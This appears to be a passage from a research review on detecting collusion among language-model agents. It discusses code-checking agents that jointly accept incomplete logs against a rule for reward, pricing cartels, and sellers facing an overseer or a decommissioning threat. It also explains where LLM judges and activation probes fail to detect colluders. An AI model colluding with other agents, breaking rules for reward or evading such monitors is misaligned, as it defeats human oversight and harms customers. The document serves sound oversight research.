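Luo and colleagues' ten runs with untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents show how misleading the independence calculation can be. Each agent accepted without the log in 72.5% of its verdicts. If their verdicts were independent, both agents would do so in 0.725² = 52.6% of episodes. They both did so in 65.0%, an excess of 12 points that looks like coordination.

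However, the agents' behavior changed over time in much the same way in every run. No pair jointly accepted in the first episode, six of the ten did in the fourth, and all ten did in the sixth and in each of the last three. Episode number therefore has the same role here as difficulty had in the earlier example. The published figures give the joint outcomes by episode and the total number of acceptances, which together imply that exactly one agent accepted in 15 episodes. The figures don't show which 15, but wherever they fell, squaring the acceptance rate within each episode and averaging the results predicts joint acceptance of between 62% and 66%, so the excess over 52.6% disappears.

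This removes a reason to infer coordination but doesn't rule coordination out. If the agents persuade each other on roughly the same schedule in every run, a comparison within episodes won't detect the persuasion. A proper reshuffle would also need each agent's own verdicts and several runs of the same task sequence to hold the tasks fixed.

In another experiment, which comes close to using a scripted partner, Luo and colleagues trained a version of the model to keep to the rule and paired it with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent beside it did so in 69.0%, compared with 72.5% beside another untrained agent, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −13.5 to +5.5 points. So an untrained Qwen agent accepts without the log about as often even when its partner rarely does. The trained agent still sent messages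 and did good work, and the experiment can't rule out that these affected its partner. But it is strong evidence against the idea that this model accepts without the log because its partner does.

In the same experiment, the untrained agent accepted in all 17 episodes in which the trained agent did. This seems to suggest coordination, but timing could also explain it. If the untrained agent had a constant 69% chance of accepting, a complete overlap would happen by luck about once in 550 attempts. But the trained agent never accepted in the first three episodes, and untrained agents accept almost every time once a run is well under way. If the untrained agent's rate was 95% in those 17 episodes, the chance of a complete overlap is about 42%.

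As a control for the reward, Cahyono tested 45 pairs that communicated as usual but never received one. None jointly accepted in any of ten episodes, so contact alone doesn't produce the behavior in those three models. Cahyono also found that an agent that has begun to accept often keeps accepting when paired with a new partner, which is consistent with each agent having its own habit.

This doesn't settle what happens with other models. For Qwen3.6-27B, agents responding separately to the same feedback would explain most of the published data. Coordination is much more plausible for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose agents openly agreed in 90% of cases, but confirming it would take an experiment with a no-contact condition.

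### Models that pick the same option

Models can match each other's choices even when they have no feedback and no history to learn from. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The questions have no right answer, and success means choosing what others choose. To score the answers, they used the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer:

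CI = the sum, over all options j, of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of participants and mⱼ the number who chose option j. If ten agents face four options and split 7, 2, 1 and 0, the index is (42 + 2 + 0)/90 ≈ 0.49. Random choice would give about 0.25.

Depending on the instructions, participants had to simply pick an answer, guess what another participant would choose, or try to coordinate. In the main comparison, the models matched each other more than people did when told only to pick, and the gap narrowed under the other two instructions. A tester who measured only the "coordinate" version might credit the models with anticipating each other, when much of their agreement was present without any request to coordinate.

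Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family match substantially more often, because their answers vary less. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate justifications and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list.

Habits of this kind can raise agents' payoffs. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents both choose action A and receive 3 and 2. If they had randomized as one of the game's Nash equilibria prescribes, each would have averaged 1.2. The agents share an underlying model but have no communication channel or shared memory. The paper's experiments rotate the labels on the actions so that a preference for a position isn't mistaken for skill at coordinating. A tester can also give each agent the options in a different order. If the agents then stop agreeing, their agreement depended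 on the position of the options.

The same concern applies to prices. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes a market in which two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model, and a bias inside that model is one of the main quantities in its theory. If the model is biased toward high prices, both sellers will charge them even if neither responds to the other. One check is to have a single copy set prices against a scripted rival that always charges the competitive price. If the copy still charges 1.80 in the example market, where its best reply is 1.473, then a high price from two copies is not good evidence that they are coordinating. Another useful check is to pair models from different families, but a drop in prices would be ambiguous because unrelated models may also be worse at interpreting each other's signals.

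### Accounts with the same operator

Moltbook, a forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents had founded a mock religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity, and the press treated this as group behavior the agents had developed themselves. But people operated the agents, and many agents shared an operator. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents. The operators also write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

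Some of the agents' shared habits came from the platform, Moltbook. Before a security breach shut it down for 44 hours, 17.2% of posts used the phrase "my human" or similar language. Li traces this to Moltbook's standard instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with. Agents that never read each other's posts would still have picked up the phrase.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity people drove directly. Agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Accounts below 0.5 were counted as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts,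 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

The 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of human control. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular timing identifies a machine but argues that irregular timing doesn't identify a person, since agents also respond to mentions, hit rate limits and may decide not to post. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts at random on a fraction q of those occasions, its coefficient is √(1 − q). An agent that posts half the time therefore has a coefficient of 0.71 and counts as unclear, although no human is involved. Long gaps have a bigger effect. Ten posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap, give a coefficient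 of about 1.5. The shutdown alone could therefore make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced, unless the analyst leaves that gap out.

Li did not know who or what controlled any of the accounts, so the main check on the method was the restart after the shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people returned first. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before their operators did. These explanations conflict. The method also leaves out the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts.

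The evidence is stronger for four accounts that wrote about 32% of Li's main comment sample, nearly all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Their comments were more varied in wording than usual, which Li acknowledges is evidence against this. Something evidently synchronized the accounts, but a single script working through a list of posts would do that without any of them reacting to another.

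Timing also can't show where an agent's opinions come from, because an agent that posts on a perfect schedule can still repeat its owner's beliefs. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter posts, covering topics, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had not written a public description for the agent. Two agents with the same owner, or with like-minded owners, could therefore sound alike without having interacted.

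The agents may also influence each other. *MoltNet* (2026) tracked 148,000 of them for a month and reports that they converge on the norms of particular communities and enforce them. But agents in a community may also behave alike because those with similar instructions joined it. Their earlier posts would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that followed a norm before joining did not learn it there.

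## Changing the partner, the memory or the incentive

A tester who can restart a group of agents can change the partner, the memory or the reward and see whether the joint behavior continues. If it ends when one agent gets a new partner, it seems to have depended on that particular pair. If it continues, the remaining agent seems to have brought it to the new pair. If it ends when the tester removes the reward, the reward was sustaining it. If it ends when the tester erases the agents' memory, the record of earlier play was sustaining it. These inferences assume that nothing else changed, but a new partner usually lacks the old one's experience, and erasing an agent's memory removes what it learned about the task as well as any understanding it had reached with its partner.

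### Sellers fitted to one partner

Q-learning sellers come closest to showing behavior that depends on which agents are paired. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran the rematching experiment on frozen sellers mentioned earlier. The profit gain averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 in training, depending on the sellers' costs, and fell to about zero with new partners. The new partners had as much training as the old ones, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

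Eschenbaum and colleagues blame overfitting, in which each policy had adapted to the quirks of a single partner. Pairs that settled at the same high price could react quite differently to a forced price cut. When a seller from one such pair played with a seller from another, prices could end up at any of several levels, none of them the old price. Once the sellers could learn again, without exploring, profits slowly recovered to a fairly high level. The original training had taken over two million rounds on average.

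### Resuming one saved history under different conditions

Cahyono asked the same question about language-model agents in the code-checking task, where every acceptance breaks the rule about complete logs. Pairs played with the usual reward until the second episode in which both agents accepted. Cahyono counted collusion as formed at that point, saved both agents' memories, and repeatedly resumed the same history with one thing changed. Each history serves as its own control, so differences between pairs don't affect the comparison.

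The study used 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. Most conditions lasted five episodes.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
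| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Stopping or reversing the reward

The never-rewarded pairs described earlier showed that the reward was needed to start the collusion, but it evidently wasn't needed to sustain it, at least for five episodes. Agents that noticed only that the reward messages had stopped might have assumed they were still earning points, but most pairs kept colluding even after a notice that rewards were no longer given. Also removing the instruction to maximize reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt made no difference (59%).

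The notice may have had some effect on GPT-6-Luna. Joint acceptance was 22 points lower than after the silent stop, but it fell in only 8 of the 15 histories, so the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The task also matters. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents answered questions by searching databases instead of checking code. Joint acceptance continued in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop, but in only 1 of 25 after the notice.

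If collusion is defined as requiring the agents to benefit, acceptance that continues without a reward is probably not collusion. Cahyono describes what persists as a belief that summaries are good enough evidence.

The penalty was 10 points for each acceptance without the complete log. By the earlier estimate for Qwen, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3, so the penalty made rejecting better by less than 3 points. The agents also had only four episodes to notice this, so their failure to respond is weak evidence that incentives no longer mattered to them. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell in all 15 histories when a message naming the violation accompanied the same penalty. The rate was 19%, compared with 83% over the same four episodes without a penalty, so the explanation evidently had more effect than the points.

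### Replacing one agent

After the reward stopped, replacing one agent reduced joint acceptance to zero because the new agent never accepted incomplete logs. The agent that kept its memory still accepted them in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The joint rate alone would make the behavior seem to depend on the original pair. A tester who swaps partners should therefore report each agent's acceptance rate as well as the joint rate.

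The remaining agent's behavior depended partly on its partner. GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted in 88% of verdicts with their old partners, and Gemini agents in 100%. With a newcomer, both rates fell in 12 of 15 histories. The newcomer's messages probably caused the drop, since feedback on verdicts had stopped. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner had been replaced made no difference.

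The "replacement" in these runs was the same model in the same seat, under the same name, with its memory wiped, so changing the partner was the same intervention as wiping one agent's memory. Eschenbaum and colleagues, by contrast, matched sellers that were both fully trained. A fair comparison with Q-learning would require pairing two language-model agents that had each learned to accept with a different partner.

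If each GPT-6-Luna agent accepts 88% of the time out of its own habit, two of them should jointly accept in 0.88² = 77% of episodes. The original pairs did so in 78%. If two experienced agents from different pairs also jointly accepted in about 77%, the original pairs' shared history would have added nothing. A much lower rate would suggest that joint acceptance depended on that history.

When the reward continued, collusion often returned. In 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, the new pair jointly accepted at least twice within five episodes of the swap, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents were fresh. For Gemini, this happened in 13 of 15 runs after a swap and 4 of 15 with two fresh agents. For DeepSeek, it happened in every run under both conditions, because even fresh pairs soon start accepting.

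With GPT-6-Luna, the pair returned to collusion sooner mainly because one agent was already accepting. The experienced agent accepted in 75% of its verdicts and the newcomer in 40%. If they had decided independently, the joint rate would have been 30% (0.75 × 0.40), close to the observed 33%. The newcomer's rate was higher than the 31% for agents in fresh pairs, but not consistently across histories, so the faster return doesn't show that its partner persuaded it. With Gemini, the experienced agent does seem to have influenced the newcomer. Gemini newcomers accepted in 49% of verdicts beside an experienced agent and in 22% in fresh pairs, and the rate was higher in 13 of 15 histories.

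Bringing in another model didn't prevent collusion from returning either. It formed again in 69 of 90 runs across all six combinations of different models. Cahyono ran these combinations only with the reward on, so the results can't show how an experienced agent behaves beside a different model when the reward is off.

These agents also showed little sign of protecting each other. In a side experiment with 10 GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. The partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no", but all 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful.

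With only fifteen histories per model, the estimates are imprecise. Fresh GPT-6-Luna pairs began colluding in 2 of 15 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 38%. Even 0 of 15 is compatible with a true rate of around 20%. Running the same history twice, as Cahyono did for GPT-6-Luna's swaps, adds less information than running a second history. The study also includes only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer to start might stop more easily.

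### Removing all or part of the memory

Wiping both memories when the reward stopped ended the behavior in every history. This locates it somewhere in the text the agents had kept, but doesn't distinguish a shared understanding from two private lessons about what earns points. Cahyono therefore also deleted one kind of text at a time from both agents:

| Text removed when the reward stopped | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
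|---|---|---|---|
| Past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

GPT-6-Luna needed the chat, but the chat alone wasn't enough. Joint acceptance fell to 3% when the reflections and verdict reasons were both removed and the chat was kept. DeepSeek seems to have stored the same lesson in several places, so removing any one of them made no difference. Gemini's result depended on how the collusion had started. Without the chat, joint acceptance continued in 22 of 23 episodes for pairs that had openly agreed to accept, but in only 11 of 50 for the others. The 22 episodes came from only five histories. The result is surprising because the pairs had made their agreement in the chat, but Cahyono suggests that they had restated it elsewhere, for instance in their verdict reasons.

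### Are the agents just repeating themselves?

Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so an agent with several acceptances in its memory might accept again just to continue the pattern. To test this, Cahyono cut off each history before the first joint acceptance, when most past verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough. If the agents had only been repeating past verdicts, they would have kept rejecting. Instead, 88 of the first 90 verdicts were acceptances.

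This control is less decisive than the number makes it seem. The new rule allowed acceptance, and the agents' earlier rejections had mostly lost them points, so they had little reason besides habit to keep rejecting. Their acceptances had usually earned them points. The control shows that the agents can abandon a losing pattern when the rule changes, but not whether they would keep copying one that had earned them points. It is weakest for DeepSeek, whose shortened histories contained only about two rejections each.

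A small pilot with GPT-6-Luna tests repetition more directly. After the reward stopped without notice, agents in five histories could remember only their last two episodes. They jointly accepted in none of the 25 episodes that followed, although both had accepted in the most recent episode they remembered at the start. With a five-episode memory, pairs jointly accepted in 6 of the first 25 episodes and none of the next 25. Pairs with full memory did so in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods. The recent acceptances weren't enough to sustain the behavior, which faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

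Cahyono also fixed the channel that had made the rule impossible to follow. The agents learned that it could now carry complete logs, and one agent's work was deliberately faulty for three episodes. Agents with a history of collusion accepted 2 of the 135 faulty pieces, and agents with wiped memories accepted none. Cahyono concludes that fixing the channel ends the collusion immediately. The experiment shows that these agents read the logs once they could, and that they weren't accepting work automatically. However, Cahyono didn't send the same faulty work through the old channel, so it is unclear how much of it they would have accepted before the repair.

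### Why the market pilots failed

In the code-checking task, fresh agents reject, so if agents accept after an intervention, it must be because of something they kept. Two market pilots had no comparable baseline.

In the first, GPT-6-Luna agents ran the two-seller example market with a prompt from Fish and colleagues. Cahyono called a round collusive if both prices lay between about 1.70 and 2.31. Three of five markets met the criterion for formed collusion, and both prices then stayed in this range for all ten further rounds in each market, or 30 rounds in total. With one seller replaced, they were in the range for 9 of 30 rounds, and with both replaced, for 1 of 30. Prices left the range by rising above it, because fresh sellers opened near the highest price they were allowed to charge. The lower counts therefore don't show that replacing sellers restored competition.

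The second pilot was an auction with five buyers and five sellers who could chat. When the interventions began, the price was clearly above the competitive level of $90 in only one of five sessions, where it was $97.13. After that, prices didn't move in any condition. Sellers whose memories were wiped could still read the public record of past trades, which held the same information as their private records, and they matched the last price.

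### Who leads prices and who profits

Lee avoids part of this problem by recording how each model prices before it has any history. The study uses the four-seller market described earlier, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each of eleven compositions. Four compositions use a single model, six have two sellers from each of two models, and one includes all four models. The sellers in each market are together from the first round, so the comparison shows how collusion forms among different combinations of models rather than whether it survives a change of partner.

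| Models in the market | Mean profit gain | Average of the single-model markets | Model that earned most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | Claude |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | DeepSeek |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | DeepSeek |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gemini |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | Claude |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | DeepSeek |
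| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | Claude |

Gemini leads in the sense that it opens at a high price and settles at a high price. All of its sellers opened at 3.00 in every run, and all of Claude's opened at 2.50. Both prices are well above 2.05, the price that maximizes joint profit, so prices fell at first. After round 30, Gemini changed its price in only 8% of rounds and Claude in 3%, and the market tended to stay at the price it had reached. A tester could check whether the opening price explains Gemini's effect by making every seller open at 2.50.

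Gemini, the price leader, earned less than its followers. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. Its lower price brought each DeepSeek seller about 0.03 more profit per round than Gemini, in a market where the joint maximum is 0.20 each. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts. Lee compares this to the economic theory of price leadership, in which the firm that keeps the price up loses sales to firms that charge slightly less.

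Lee reports that DeepSeek consistently earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The six two-model markets support this order. Lee says the same order appears when all four models compete, but in that market Claude's sellers had a higher profit gain (0.16) than DeepSeek's (0.12).

These results complicate Lee's conclusion that collusion is a property of the model. DeepSeek's sellers had a profit gain of 0.24 among themselves, 0.39 beside Claude and 0.87 beside Gemini. Claude's ranged from 0.95 beside Gemini to 0.25 beside GPT. A model clearly keeps some habits whichever sellers it faces, such as Gemini's opening price, but whether those habits lead to high profits depends on the other sellers. GPT's habit of drifting after its rivals affected all the sellers in its markets. Only 11 of 100 markets that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

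The effect of any particular mixture is uncertain. In Lee's main test, none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its single-model average after correction for testing all seven at once. The mixture of Gemini and GPT had a mean gain of 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the second ten, under identical settings.

### Unequal models and more sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in other ways, with ten runs per condition. The main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two of these agents, told to value future profits, settled at an average of 1.80 in the two-seller market. When one faced a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version, the average was 1.78, but the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

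Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader and the smaller one the follower, but it is not clear which model led in the run they examine closely. The larger model ended with a price of about 1.75 and the smaller with about 1.80, which would give them profits of 0.34 and 0.30. As in most of Lee's markets, the seller with the lower price earned more.

They also found that adding sellers weakened collusion, but they compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. That benchmark is too high for larger markets. The table shows benchmarks recomputed with the earlier formulas, with nq replacing 2q in the joint-profit formula, where n is the number of sellers.

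| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Markup reported | Markup recomputed | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the price that maximizes joint profit, and four charged as large a markup over the competitive price as two did. By the price index, collusion weakens with four and five sellers but doesn't disappear. The figure for five is the lowest seller's price in the last round, so the average was at least that high. The five-seller markets also failed Keppo and colleagues' test for stable prices, which requires all sellers to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. That is harder with five sellers, whatever price they charge.

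Changing the incentive in the prompt had a large effect. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged 1.47, the competitive price. But in a smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini, agents given the same instruction charged 1.05. That price is barely above cost and would earn each seller about a tenth of the competitive profit. An instruction to avoid collusion had almost the same result. A price drop after such a change may therefore reflect worse pricing as well as less collusion.

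When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning seller, prices stayed close to competitive, at 1.51 when the Q-learner was frozen. They conclude that the two kinds of program can't read each other's signals. However, they had trained the Q-learner with another Q-learner, and Q-learners trained that way also stop sustaining high prices when paired with a Q-learner they didn't train with. The study lacks a control that pairs Q-learners from different training runs under the same conditions. If their prices fell just as far, the change of partner would be enough to explain the result.

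## Reading messages, stated reasons and internal activations

Forced price cuts and partner swaps test what agents do, but many claims of collusion are also about what agents intend. Researchers look for evidence of intent in the messages agents send, the reasoning they write before acting, and the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it writes. Courts give communication between competitors special weight, but a judge can read the messages directly. Researchers with thousands of runs usually have a second program score the text or activations, and the score may rise for reasons other than collusion.

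### Scoring sellers' notes in an auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to judge what other models wrote. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. In every round, software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In the main sessions, the agents ran on GPT-4.1. They kept memories and a page of strategy notes, and each seller could send the other sellers one message per round.

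A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each seller's coordination in each round from 1 (very low or none) to 4 (very high). It read the seller's plan, memory and notes but not its messages, so that Agrawal and colleagues could see how much intent to collude the reasoning showed by itself. In some sessions, a separate "overseer" scored the messages. The sellers knew about the overseer, and after a score of 4, they were all limited to five characters per message from then on. In other sessions, the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers with poor profit margins.

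| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and threat from the executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Coordination scores were higher when sellers could send messages, lower with the overseer, and very high from the start under the executive's threat. Asking prices followed the same pattern. But sellers who could send messages earned less on average than those who couldn't, though the uncertainty is large. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests they sold roughly 43 lots per session, compared with 80 without messages. Selling all 150 possible lots at $90 would have earned them $1,500. If collusion has to benefit the colluders, these sellers at most attempted it.

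The market clears at any price between $80 and $100, because all five sellers then want to sell one lot and all five buyers want to buy one. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but it is only the midpoint of that range. An average of $90.52 is also within the range, so it is weak evidence of collusion, whatever is in the notes.

Agrawal and colleagues checked the judge by having it score 500 rounds ten times each. The scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it measures coordination. A judge that gave a 4 whenever a seller wrote "undercut" would be just as consistent.

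The scores may not measure collusion, for two reasons. First, the judge wasn't shown the messages, but sellers discussed them in notes that it could read. One seller wrote that messaging confirmed "a unified front". Second, the executive's threat gave every seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, which is a common cause of the kind discussed earlier. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers under pressure may have been reluctant to cut prices even if they weren't colluding. A useful control would score a single seller whose four rivals follow a fixed script. If that seller also scores 3 or 4, the judge is responding to ordinary patience.

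### When the reasoning doesn't follow the price

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports experiments in the two-seller example market. The main agent is a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before setting a price. Two copies told to maximize long-run profit charged an average of 1.669 over 300 rounds, which gave a profit gain of 0.44.

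The experimenters gave a judge each agent's reasoning, asked whether the agent was colluding over prices, and recorded the probability that the judge's next word would be "Yes". If that probability is 34%, the other 66% is split between "No" and every other possible word. The judge leans toward no if "No" has 60%, but toward yes if "No" has 20%. The 34% can be read as the chance that the agent is colluding only if a check shows that about 34% of the texts with this score come from colluding agents.

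A high "Yes" probability shows that the text resembles what the judge associates with collusion. If the stated reasoning doesn't reflect why the agent chose its price, a high or low probability is weak evidence about the cause.

To test this, the experimenters kept the prompt the same and changed the prices by altering the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. They picked the 50 rounds from earlier games that most raised expected future profit and the 50 that most lowered it. They averaged the activations over the agents' reasoning in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while an agent writes pushes the agent toward higher or lower prices.

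| Condition | Average price | Profit gain | Judge's "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered toward competition (−50) | 1.494 | 0.013 | 32.4% |
| Not steered | 1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% |
| Steered toward collusion (+35) | 1.738 | 0.625 | 32.4% |
| Steered toward collusion (+50) | 1.766 | 0.781 | 33.7% |
| Told to collude, not steered | 1.782 | 0.611 | 42.0% |

The "Yes" probability hardly changed while the profit gain rose from almost nothing to nearly 0.8. The judge can respond to the text, since agents told to collude (last row) scored higher. Agents steered by +35 had about the same profit gain as those agents but scored much lower. The judge seems to detect whether agents write about colluding rather than whether their prices are collusive.

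The paper concludes that steering changes behavior without changing what the reasoning means. That seems too strong given its own figures. The judge's probability that the reasoning pointed to a price increase rose from 49.5% to 54.4% between the two extremes, and its correlation with steering was statistically significant. Seven judges also scored the reasoning from 1 to 10. The pooled scores had a weak negative correlation with steering (−0.28, p = 0.054), but they combined judges that use different parts of the scale. For two of the judges, the average score fell at every step from the most competitive agents to the most collusive, from 7.60 to 3.22 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 4.66 to 2.68 for GPT-OSS-120B. If steering had no effect on the text, a judge's seven averages, one for each steering level, would fall in that exact order about once in 5,000 attempts.

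So the reasoning did change, and some judges detected the change but scored it in the wrong direction. A tester who relied on Llama's scores would have suspected the competitive sellers of colluding.

It is also unclear whether steering raised the price by changing the agent's written reasoning. The experimenters added the vector while the agent was writing, so it could have worked by making the agent consider higher prices. A tester could check by pasting a steered agent's reasoning into an unsteered copy and seeing what price the copy names. If the copy also charges about 1.77, the reasoning was enough to produce the price, and the judges failed to recognize that reasoning as collusive. If the copy goes back to about 1.67, something other than the written reasoning raised the price.

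The owner's instructions are another possible sign of intent, but they can also mislead. When the prompt said to avoid collusion, the DeepSeek agents raised their average price to 1.900 and their profit gain fell to 0.188, which left both customers and sellers worse off. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.4 agents lowered their average price from 1.554 to 1.474, almost exactly the competitive price. The instruction is evidence of what the owner wanted, but the tester still has to check the prices. The paper proposes requiring pricing agents to pass behavioral tests before firms can use them.

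### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A tester trains it on examples from two groups, such as colluding and honest agents, to tell them apart. Probes are attractive because agents don't always put their coordination into words. In one set of experiments in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, agents stated their coordination in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

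Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent, with ties counting as half. Suppose three colluders score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three honest agents score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The colluder scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

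The best methods in that paper scored 0.99 to 1.00 when trained on committee discussions and tested on a card game, where ordinary judges of the transcript had failed. But the experimenters had told every colluder in these tests to collude and had given the honest agents no such instruction, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do. The probes worked only partly on agents that had begun colluding without an instruction.

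### Adding agents that refuse

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built a benchmark to separate the instruction from the decision. A committee of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B, discusses a case in public for four rounds and then votes between two options. The evidence supports one option, and any colluders try to get the committee to choose the other, the target. The 50 cases come from the earlier benchmark and cover 17 areas, such as hiring and research funding.

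At some point in the first three rounds, some agents receive a private instruction to steer the committee toward the target without being noticed. If there are at least two of them, they also get a private channel. Mohsin and Rahman ran 1,000 such attempts and several kinds of comparison:

- In 300 episodes, agents received the same instruction and invitation, plus a note that they had decided not to go along. They then refused in the private channel.
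- In 600 episodes, agents received a private channel and an honest reason to use it.
- In 900 episodes, agents received the instruction to collude and a statement that the choice was theirs.
- In 700 episodes, nobody received any extra instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman worded each instruction five ways and tested every probe on cases and wordings left out of its training data. Each probe used the model's activations from three middle layers at the last token (word or piece of a word) of an agent's public message.

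Mohsin and Rahman first trained a probe using the published method, on colluders and honest agents from the same discussions. The probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, meaning that a colluder scored higher than a refuser slightly less than half the time. A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. In their reconstruction, it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents without an extra instruction.

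Even a classifier with no access to the model did well on the usual comparison, between colluders and agents without instructions. It reached an AUROC of 0.883 using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. Its AUROC was only 0.542 when it had to distinguish colluders from refusers.

A new probe, trained on examples that also included refusers and other innocent agents, separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra note saying that they had declined, so the probe could have been detecting that note. To check, Mohsin and Rahman kept the messages the agents had already written, deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text before them, and recomputed the activations. The AUROC fell to 0.61, so most of the original separation depended on the deleted text. With two other models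 and a separate code-review task, the AUROC fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

The episodes in which colluders failed to act support the same conclusion. The colluders made no private deal and didn't vote for the target, but the probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% when colluders acted and 5% when agents refused.

### What a difference in scores can show

Mohsin and Rahman conclude from these results that, in general, a tester can attribute a difference in scores between two groups to one variable only if the groups differ in that variable alone, apart from what the agents write as a result. For example, if the colluders have both an instruction and a collusive aim, and the honest agents have neither, a high AUROC can't show which of the two the probe detects.

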